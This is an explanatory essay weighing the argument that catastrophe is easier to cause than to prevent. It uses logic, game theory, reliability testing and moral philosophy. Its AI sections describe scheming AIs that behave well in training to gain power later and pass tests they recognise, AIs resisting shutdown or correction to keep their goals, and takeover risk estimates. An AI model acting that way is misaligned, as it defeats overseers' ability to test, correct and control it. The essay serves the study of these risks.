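# Is catastrophe easier to cause than to prevent? The argument from the many ways things can go wrong

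## What the argument says

People who make the argument from the many ways things can go wrong conclude that very large disasters are easier to cause than to prevent. They reason that a society, machine or plan can fail in a great many ways, and that any one of them is enough for disaster, so safety requires somebody to block them all, which nobody can promise to do. Versions of the argument appear in computer security, counter-terrorism and writing about artificial intelligence (AI). If it is sound, defenders against the worst risks should expect to lose eventually, however well they work.

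A failure mode is one distinct way in which a system, plan or society can go wrong. A catastrophe is harm on a global or civilisational scale, and an existential catastrophe is the narrower case of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. To guarantee an outcome is to make it certain, not just likely, regardless of chance or what other people do. The defender is the party trying to prevent the harm, and the attacker is the party trying to cause it, though an accident has no attacker.

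Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. There are very many failure modes.
2. Nobody can find and block them all.
3. One of them is enough for catastrophe.
4. Some single act can bring one about.
5. Therefore defending against catastrophe is harder than causing it.

The first three steps describe only the defender's job. The fourth adds that a triggering act exists, but not that anybody knows which act it is, can afford it or wants to carry it out. The premises therefore don't show that preventing catastrophe is harder than causing it, because they cover only the difficulty of preventing it.

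Step 3 also shifts between two meanings of "failure mode". If it means a way for a catastrophe to happen, then one is enough by definition, but it is no longer obvious that there are very many. If it means any way for something to go wrong, there are certainly very many, but most cause only repairable damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how advanced AI might cause a civilisation-scale disaster, separates the two meanings by requiring both a mechanism powerful enough to cause such a disaster and safeguards too weak to stop or contain it. A dangerous capability may never be deployed, and people may contain a serious failure after it starts.

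### Two early statements

Aristotle gave the counting half of the argument in the fourth century BC. In the part of the *Nicomachean Ethics* headed *Defining Moral Virtue in terms of the Mean*, he describes virtue as a mid-point between too much and too little. A person can feel too much or too little anger, fear or confidence, by any amount. There are therefore many ways to fail and only one to succeed, so "to miss the mark is easy, to hit it is difficult". The difficulty comes entirely from the smallness of the target, since nobody is trying to make the archer miss. Safety may not be a small target in the same sense, because a year without a catastrophe can go in countless ways. A related modern claim, by Persson and Savulescu in *On the prospects of longtermism*, is that harming is practically easier than benefiting.

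The best-known statement of the argument that involves an attacker dates from October 1984. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and her cabinet were staying for their party conference. The bomb killed five people and left Thatcher unhurt. In a message issued that day, the IRA told her that it had been unlucky, but "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always" (reprinted in The Journal's *30 years ago tonight, the IRA tried to murder Margaret Thatcher*, 2014).

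The IRA never killed Thatcher. She signed the Anglo-Irish Agreement with the Irish government in November 1985, left office in 1990 and died of a stroke in 2013. McIntyre (2024), in a study of the bombing's effect on her premiership, notes that her death would have been only the second killing of a serving British prime minister, after Spencer Perceval's in 1812. Her survival does not refute the IRA's statement, which concerned what each side needed and was not a forecast, but it does show that an attacker who needs to be lucky only once may still never be lucky.

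Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) apply the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. They write that ordinary computer security aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, but safety for a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, has to aim for zero because a single failure might leave no chance of recovery. They think zero is unachievable and offer a "Fundamental Theorem of Security": every security system will eventually fail, and if yours has not, "just wait longer". Yampolskiy (2018) repeats the claim in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*.

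They support it with a list of examples. Thieves have picked locks and emptied vaults, prisoners have escaped from the most secure prisons, and assassins have killed guarded leaders. These examples show that every familiar kind of protection has failed somewhere, but not that every protected thing eventually comes to harm. Thatcher, a guarded leader, is a counterexample to that stronger claim. Her security failed at Brighton, but she survived and lived another twenty-eight years.

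### All and some

These versions rest on a point of logic. A "failure mode" here means strictly a way for the catastrophe itself to happen. To say that we are safe is to make an "all" statement, that all failure modes fail to occur, while to say that a catastrophe happens is to make a "some" statement, that at least one occurs. A single occurrence is therefore enough to make the first statement false and the second true.

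Computer scientists have made this idea precise. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, for example that two processes never enter a protected section of code at the same time. If a run violates a safety property, there is a point in the run after which no continuation can satisfy it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later.

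A single breach shows that a safety claim is false, but if the future is open-ended, no record without a breach, however long, can show that it is true. This makes a breach irreversible in a purely logical sense. Once two processes have collided, the claim "they never collide" stays false, even if the program recovers a millisecond later and nobody notices. Whether the damage lasts is a separate, factual question.

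The "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every system will eventually fail, has the form of a liveness property, a claim that something good will eventually happen, except that here the eventual event is failure. No amount of observed safety could therefore count against it. This also makes it uninformative, since it holds whether a system fails next week or in ten million years.

Whether a claim is about all cases or only some doesn't determine how likely it is. The claim that no meteorite will hit any house on this street tonight covers every meteorite and every house, and it is almost certainly true, even though a single impact would make it false.

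If several barriers stand on each path to disaster, as in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, catastrophe requires *all* the barriers on some path to fail, while safety requires *some* barrier to hold on every path. Since each condition now includes both an "all" and a "some", which is harder to meet depends on how many paths there are and how good the barriers on them are.

A passage in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* points out that one working approach would refute the pessimist's own claim that safe AI is impossible, because that claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of. The passage compares such claims to old assurances that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine.

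### Three meanings of "harder"

The conclusion that defence is harder than attack can mean at least three things. It can be about whether the attacker can guarantee catastrophe and whether the defender can guarantee safety. It can be about how much the attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much the defender must spend to stop the attack, a ratio called the offence-defence balance. Or it can be about whether catastrophe or safety is more likely, given what both sides actually do.

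Whether defence is harder than attack can depend on whether "harder" refers to guarantees, cost or probability. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a year on a building, at a cost of £10,000, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The owner spends £1 million a year on guards, without whom every attempt would succeed. Neither side can guarantee its outcome, so they are level on that measure. Defence is much harder in terms of cost, because the owner spends 100 times as much as the attacker. But attack is much harder in terms of probability, because the owner has a 99.9% chance of getting through any given year without a successful attack.

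Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between these comparisons. The premises rule out a guarantee of safety, because nobody can block *every* failure mode, but the conclusion that frightens people is about probability. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) accepts that no single AI safety technique guarantees a sufficiently high level of safety, then calculates the risk that remains when several are combined. One technique with a 0.01 chance of failing leaves a 0.01 chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each have a 0.1 chance of failing leave a chance of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if any one of them is enough to prevent disaster and they fail independently. Independence is a strong assumption, and techniques with a shared weakness don't meet it. Still, the example shows that disaster can be extremely unlikely even when safety isn't guaranteed.

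### No guarantee of safety, no guarantee of catastrophe

Even if the comparison is only about guarantees, the fact that the defender cannot guarantee safety does not by itself imply that the attacker can guarantee catastrophe. Game theory shows when that inference is valid.

de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, study contests in which one player tries to bring a system into a target state and the other tries to keep it out. With catastrophe as the target, the first player is the attacker and the second the defender. A winning strategy is a plan that wins whatever the opponent does, so having one is the same as having a guarantee.

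If the defender has no winning strategy, then for every defence there is some attack that beats it. The attacker has a winning strategy only if a single attack beats every defence. The second condition is much stronger, and the first can hold without it, just as every lock can have a key that opens it even if no single key opens every lock.

The stronger statement does follow in one class of games. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states the theorem that one player has a winning strategy in every finite two-player game that must end in a win for one side, involves no chance, and lets both players see everything that has happened. The proof works backwards from the end. Every final position is a win for one of the players. One move earlier, the position is won for the player to move if she can reach a position that is won for her, and otherwise it is won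 for her opponent. Repeating this step labels every position back to the first. If the rules allow draws, there is a third possibility, which Amir and Evstigneev (2016), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, describe as both players having unbeatable strategies.

(The result usually carries the name of Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that Zermelo was mostly after something else, namely how quickly a player in a winning position can force the win, and that he did not argue backwards from the end. They credit László Kalmár, writing in 1928/29, with a clear formulation of the modern theorem.)

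The textbook's example also bears on steps 1 and 2. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever brings it to 100 wins. The first player opens with 1 and then answers each number *k* with 11 − *k*, so the total after her turns runs 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89 and 100. Her opponent has nine turns with ten options each, which gives a billion possible lines of play, and loses in all of them. She does not need to examine each one because a single short rule covers them all, so a huge number of threats does not by itself rule out a guarantee.

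When players can't see each other's moves, there may be no strategy that guarantees either side a win. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) shows this with matching pennies, in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal them. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Similarly, suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors and an intruder picks one, with neither seeing the other's choice in time. Any fixed choice by either loses to one of the opponent's options. The best either can do is toss a coin, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the opponent does. Chance can also rule out a guaranteed win when no moves are hidden. If a die decides whether a lock holds, no plan by either side is certain to work.

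Repetition complicates this. In a game described by de Alfaro and colleagues, one player throws a snowball at one of two windows while the other stands behind one of them, and they play again after every miss. If the thrower picks a window by tossing a coin each time, the other player's chance of escaping ten throws is 1 in 1,024, and over endless rounds the chance of a hit is 1. They call this "almost-sure" rather than "sure" winning, because an endless run of misses remains possible. In another of their games, a player can get as close to certainty as he likes but never reach it. Randomising matters, because *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (Carayol, Löding and Serre, 2015) shows that in a repeated game of the same kind, neither player has a winning strategy if neither may randomise.

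The snowball thrower example puts the IRA's message in mathematical form, but it depends on three conditions that the message left out: the thrower can keep going forever, his chance of success never falls, and nobody stops him. The last condition did not hold for the Brighton bomber, whom the British police arrested the following summer.

Each premise raises a question of fact. Do more ways to fail make failure more likely? Can tests or proofs cover failures that nobody has listed? How much does an attacker gain from choosing where to strike? How fast do small risks add up over years and across people? Can one act do harm on a civilisational scale, and would anyone get a second try afterwards?

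## Whether more ways to fail make failure more likely

The moral philosophers Persson and Savulescu argue that harm is easier to do than good, largely because good outcomes need many things to go right. They made this argument in a 2008 paper and again in their book *Unfit for the Future*, as part of a case for improving human morality by biological means. The paper's example was the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people within a few minutes. They wrote that almost nobody ever gets the chance to save 32 lives in that time.

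Persson and Savulescu (2011) give a more everyday example in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. Anyone who has a car and lives in a crowded area could drive into a group of people on any day and kill several of them. Few drivers will ever have the opportunity to save as many, because those people would already have to be in danger and the driver would have to be able to rescue them. They think organised things in general are easier to destroy than to preserve. They compare a life to a house of cards, since a body stays alive only while a huge number of conditions hold, and removing one of them can be enough to kill it.

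They also think that a killing does more harm than a rescue does good, even where the two are equally easy. The killer takes away the victim's whole future, while the rescuer supplies only one of the many things a person needs to have a future, and so deserves only part of the credit for it. This argument fails on their own definition of benefiting someone, which is making her better off than she would have been without the act. If a passer-by pulls a child out of a pond and she lives another seventy years, the rescue makes her seventy years better off. She would have lost the same seventy years if somebody had drowned her. Both figures depend on her having food, medicine and ordinary luck during those years.

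### Harris's counterexamples

*Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) gives several examples of large rescues. In December 2009 a man tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit with 290 people aboard, and another passenger, Jasper Schuringa, stopped him by jumping on him. This saved nine times as many people as died in the Virginia Tech shooting, in a comparable time. Giving 32 children a dose of polio vaccine on a sugar lump also takes about as long as the shooting did. Vaccines took a long time to develop, but so did semi-automatic handguns.

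Persson and Savulescu answer that they never denied any of this. They claim that people have fewer opportunities to save many lives than to take them. Schuringa could save a plane full of people only because somebody was trying to blow up the plane, while a driver could kill many people wherever there is a crowd. They accept that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective charities, but attribute this to global inequality and to the work of those who built the charities.

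This is convincing as a claim about opportunity, but it is little help in estimating how much harm to expect, because people don't take most of their opportunities to do harm. Millions of drivers pass crowds every day, and hardly any of them drive into one. Pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, as the two philosophers themselves point out, but laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. The philosophers ask the reader to imagine that these laws and measures don't exist, to make the comparison with charities fair, but an estimate of how likely harm is has to include them.

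Smallpox is the best test of whether people can do good on the scale of the worst harms. Persson and Savulescu put the number of people it killed in the twentieth century at 300 million, and Harris cites a range of 300 to 500 million. The World Health Organization's eradication campaign ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. Harris's main point is that permanent prevention saves the victims of every future year as well as this year's. At 3 million deaths a year, the average implied by the lower figure, eradication would have saved about 147 million lives in the 49 years since the campaign ended. The true number is clearly enormous, but it could be quite different from this estimate because vaccination had already cut deaths before 1967 and the world's population has grown since.

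So people can do good on the scale of a catastrophe. What remains of the original claim is that harm takes less effort. The campaign needed a vaccine, ten years and the cooperation of the whole world, and Persson and Savulescu argue that a deliberate release of the virus could kill as many people much faster and with less medical knowledge. They may well be right, but a harm that takes little effort is still unlikely if few people want to do it and others are watching for those who do.

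Harris writes that if a madman could destroy the world in an instant by setting off a doomsday machine, somebody else could save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu reply that the rescuer does less good than the madman would have done harm, since another madman may turn up tomorrow, or an asteroid. They add that nobody can ensure safety, as Harris agrees, but that it is possible to ensure death. Whether safety can be guaranteed is a separate question from whether a rescue is easy. Somebody may have to repeat the rescue, but that alone doesn't make any of the rescues difficult.

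### Motives and accidents

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason to expect the opposite in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Even the worst atrocities were mostly means to other ends or side effects of pursuing them. He concludes that the best possible future is much more likely than the worst possible one.

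In their 2024 reply, Persson and Savulescu grant MacAskill's point about motives. But they argue that people who favour themselves and those close to them will often harm others in the process, and that some will start wars for power or wealth without wanting anybody to suffer for its own sake. They also note that MacAskill compares only the best and worst futures. Even if the best is more likely than the worst, some moderately bad future may be more likely than either.

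Then they turn to accidents. They write that if things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well, unintended effects will much more probably make things worse. This infers a probability from a count of outcomes without justifying the step. The step would be justified if every outcome were equally likely, like drawing a ball blindly from a bag. Some accidents are a bit like that. For example, a random change to a working engine will rarely improve it. But engineers design engines to keep running despite small faults, and drivers who notice a strange noise go to a garage. How often accidents end badly depends on such safeguards as well as on the number of possible bad outcomes.

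### A thousand parts

More ways to fail do make failure much more likely in a weakest-link system like the house of cards, which fails if any one of its parts fails. If such a system has *n* parts that each work with probability *p*, and they fail independently of one another, the whole system works with probability *p*ⁿ. With 1,000 parts that are each 99.9% reliable, that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 parts, it is about 1 in 22,000.

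The result assumes that the new parts are as unreliable as the old ones and that nothing takes over when a part breaks. If each of the 1,000 parts has an independent spare, the chance that a part and its spare both fail is one in a million. The system now has 2,000 parts that can break instead of 1,000, but its chance of failure has dropped from 63% to 0.1%.

It also depends on independence. In general, the chance that at least one of several failures happens is no smaller than the chance of the likeliest one and no larger than all their chances added together:

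max *pᵢ* ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …

Each of the original 1,000 parts has a 0.1% chance of failing, and these chances add up to 100%. If we know only the number of parts and their reliability, the chance that at least one fails could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if the parts only ever fail all at once, and 100% if there is always exactly one broken part.

The right-hand side of the formula also shows that a system can have infinitely many failure modes and still be very safe. If the first has a chance of 1 in 2,000, the second 1 in 4,000, and so on, halving each time, the chance that any of them occurs is at most 1 in 1,000. A machine that can fail only by jamming, but jams every other time it is used, is far more likely to fail.

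The number of failure modes also depends partly on how finely we divide them. A punctured tyre can count as one failure mode, as four if we distinguish between the wheels, or as thousands if we distinguish between all the spots on the tread where a nail could go in, but the driver's chance of a puncture is the same however we count.

When we have a good record of how often something fails, counting more failure modes should lower our estimate of how likely each one is. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country has very roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the next year. If her survival depends on a million separate conditions, each has around a one in a billion chance of failing that year. If it depends on a billion conditions, each has around a one in a trillion chance. Bodies can be this reliable because evolution weeded out the fragile ones and because they repair themselves. New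 technologies have no such record, which is why it is so tempting to judge their risk by counting the ways they could fail.

### Counting arguments about AI

Developers train a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on a set of examples. Many different networks could do equally well on the examples but behave differently afterwards. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but a much more capable AI with such preferences might do something else entirely.

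Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies the idea to schemers, AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that score well. He prefers a looser version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because so many kinds of schemer are possible, unless there is some reason to think training avoids them. An obvious objection is that people build working cars even though almost every arrangement of a car's parts fails to be one.

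Belrose and Pope (2024) reply to the counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They consider a network learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair while getting all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. The share of these that gets even half of the unseen pairs right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. By the logic of counting, the network should memorise the examples and get nearly everything else wrong, but such networks do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

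Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that bad networks are available and that ordinary training avoids them. The experimenters produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored under 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%, by rewarding them for doing badly on some additional examples. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

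Counting possible outcomes gives a probability only if we also know how likely each one is, and treating them all as equally likely is a stronger assumption than it seems. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on an AI safety forum, illustrates this with an old puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle from edge to edge. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? If "random" means joining two random points on the edge, the answer is 1/3. If it means picking a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If it means picking a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint, the answer is 1/4. All three methods treat their options as equally likely, so the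 question has no right answer until we know how the line is drawn.

Defenders of the counting argument mostly accept this and want to repair the count. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who both work on AI safety, argued for counting settings of the network's internal numbers instead of behaviours. A simple behaviour leaves many of those numbers free to take any value, so far more settings produce it. Addition is simpler than a table of a hundred million arbitrary answers, so this count correctly predicts that the network learns to add. Defenders say it still predicts trouble with goals, because the goals people would want an AI to have are complicated. One reply in the same discussion was that it is unclear what the counting adds if the predictions depend only on simplicity.

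A related dispute concerns a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. It shows that, in a certain mathematical model, most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either enter a room from which it can reach several further states or shut down for good. If we give each state a value and consider all the ways of swapping those values among the states, at least as many of the resulting sets of values favour entering the room as favour shutting down. People have taken this as a reason to expect AIs to resist being switched off.

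Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. A man who sees an old lady waiting to cross the road could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list quickly increases the number of rearranged values that favour a crime, but it hardly makes the old lady less safe. Thorstad also replaces the theorem's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. So either dangerous AIs are easy to deal with, because we can offer them a big enough Dreamland, or the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what an agent will choose.

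Gyges (2026), in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that a working protein is too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance. Mutations are random but natural selection isn't, and new proteins come from old ones that already work. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. Similarly, developers start from existing systems and from data that people produced, rather than drawing AIs at random from all possible minds.

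This is right about counting, but it doesn't settle what training selects for. Training can only reward what an AI does. Carlsmith writes that if an AI has learned to want gold coins over all time, its developers can offer it more coins later for giving up some now, and correct it when it accepts. That works as long as the AI doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, it may turn the offer down to avoid correction and keep its goal. Selection found the network that could add because the bad networks gave wrong answers, but it can't distinguish between two AIs that give the same answers for different reasons.

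A case from the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay gives some support to both sides. An AI learned to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right, and kept doing so when the experimenters moved the coin, so it had picked up one of the many wrong goals that fitted its training. But putting the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody removes one reason for a high estimate, but a very low estimate needs its own evidence about how training shapes what AIs want. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried to reason about this directly by drawing a diagram of causes and effects for a coding AI, to work out which patterns of thinking the rewards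 in its training would strengthen.

### How lists change estimates

People who can't look up the probability of a disaster often estimate it by listing the ways it could happen, and the list itself affects their estimate. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed this with the example of a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that splits a failure into its possible causes. The one in this study had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

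People who saw the full tree gave 7.8 out of 100 to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so by the first group's estimates that branch should have received 46.8, but the second group gave it only 14.0. They had failed to account for most of the probability of the missing causes. Professional mechanics made the same mistake.

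Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, tested how dividing a category into specific causes affects its judged probability. They asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Each student judged either a broad category or its specific causes. Students put the probability that a person had died of natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%. Dividing unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32% to 53%.

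Natural causes account for more than nine in ten American deaths, so the longer list made one estimate more accurate and the other less accurate. Somebody who reads a detailed catalogue of ways for civilisation to collapse will probably give a higher estimate than somebody who only hears the question, but we can't tell from that difference alone whose estimate is closer to the truth. Readers of a short catalogue will tend to forget whatever its author left out, which can make their estimates too low.

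### Three ways to divide up the risk from AI

Forecasters of existential catastrophe from AI usually break the question into parts and multiply. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks it into six steps, all of which have to happen by 2070. The percentages are his, and each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals (65%).
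2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned systems, meaning ones that behave as their designers intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has lost all power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

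The product is about 5%. Someone who now regards the first two steps as certain, and leaves the others alone, gets about 10%.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks this is the wrong way round. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) argues that survival is the outcome that requires a long list of things to go right. The world has to be in a state where somebody can use advanced AI to make things go well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI has to function well enough internally to use it properly. Each of these breaks down into further conditions.

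*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival, but it lists ways to achieve it. In the first, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In the second, humanity bans the research. In the third, powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying us, and in the fourth, people reliably detect and disable any that lack such goals. One success is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each, it is 1 in 10,000, and at 10% each, it is about 66%.

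(The preprint has two slips here. It describes the optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival differ by a factor of about three. It also gives a range of 24% to 81% for somebody who puts each story at between 5% and 25%, where the lower figure should be 32%.)

Humanity survives if any link in Carlsmith's chain breaks, just as it survives if any one of the survival stories comes true. Soares's list works the opposite way, because every condition on it must hold for humanity to survive. The table shows the chance of disaster when a forecaster gives the same probability to every item on a list. For Soares's list, it includes only the three main conditions.

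| Structure | 50% for every item | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, all needed for disaster | 1.6% | 12% | 53% |
| Four survival stories, one needed for survival | 6.25% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Three conditions, all needed for survival | 87.5% | 66% | 27% |

The 50% column shows most clearly how much the choice of list matters. A forecaster who has no idea about any of the items and gives each one 50% gets a final estimate of anywhere from 1.6% to 87.5%, depending on which list she was given. The 70% and 90% columns mix pessimists with optimists, because a high probability is bad news in the first row and good news in the other two.

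Someone with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from any complete and correct breakdown of the same event. To reach 50%, she would have to give each of the six steps about 89%, each survival story about 16%, or each of the three conditions about 79%. People rarely do this, because they judge each item mostly on its own and avoid numbers near 0 or 100%.

Judging each item on its own is a mistake when the items are connected. If the first four of Carlsmith's steps have happened, safeguards have gone badly wrong, so the fifth is more likely than it looks today. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AIs in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control, so the third and fourth survival stories tend to fail together. A forecaster who overlooks such connections will underestimate the chance of disaster with either of these lists but overestimate it with Soares's,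 because a world competent enough to meet one of his conditions is more likely to meet the others.

The lists are also incomplete. Carlsmith's six steps describe one route to catastrophe, so his 5% doesn't cover others, such as terrorists using an obedient AI. Cappelen and colleagues try to include misuse, but their figures aren't directly comparable with his because they look thousands of years ahead and count a drastic fall in population or the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They also mention further ways to survive, such as rival AIs that keep each other in check, and suggest adding a branch for "other survival stories". People may give that branch too little probability, as they did with "all other problems" in the example of the car that wouldn't start.

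## Why no test or proof covers every failure

Any list of failure modes may be incomplete, so engineers also use methods that don't need a complete list. A test can expose a failure nobody thought of, and a proof can cover a huge number of cases at once, as the short rule for winning the race to 100 does. Step 2 of the argument, that nobody can find and block every failure mode, implies that these methods fall short too. They don't provide certainty, but in some cases they come so close that the difference hardly matters.

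### Testing

In 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. There are usually too many cases to try. A program that multiplies two 64-bit numbers can receive about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different pairs. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years, almost a trillion times the age of the universe.

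Testing can still give an upper bound on how often a system fails. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, *n* independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the chance of failure per trial is below 3/*n*. If that chance is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n* and lower when *p* is higher. So 3,000 trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

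Airliners need far lower failure rates than that. The usual requirement for a critical system is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from any given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

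By the rule of three, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. One copy of the system would have to run for about 342,000 years, or a thousand copies for 342 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system only just met that target, the average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

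Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a program is to keep working after it passes a test. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, then on their model of ignorance the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance is 99% for the next ten hours, 50% for the next thousand, and one in a million for the next billion. Someone with good reasons to trust the program from the start can be more optimistic, but almost all of her confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

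Fixing bugs during testing brings smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers tried to repair it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure grew 3.6 times, while the total testing time grew almost twelve times. Common bugs show up early, so the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, so the hours the system ran without failure before the repair are weaker evidence that it is reliable now.

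Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote, in the hope that they rarely fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are hard for everybody.

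A connection between two versions' failures is very hard to detect in a good system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the system was about a thousand times safer than it is.

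Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing shrinks to 16 days. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini write that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts now are whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly. They add that they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system.

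These calculations all assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Carlsmith describes schemers, AIs that behave well in training to gain power later. They would pass any number of tests that they recognised as tests.

### When the risk assessment is wrong

Some dangers are too great to test, so scientists calculate their probability from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, the probability we actually want is

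P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose we also think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in a million to the overall chance of disaster, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the total.

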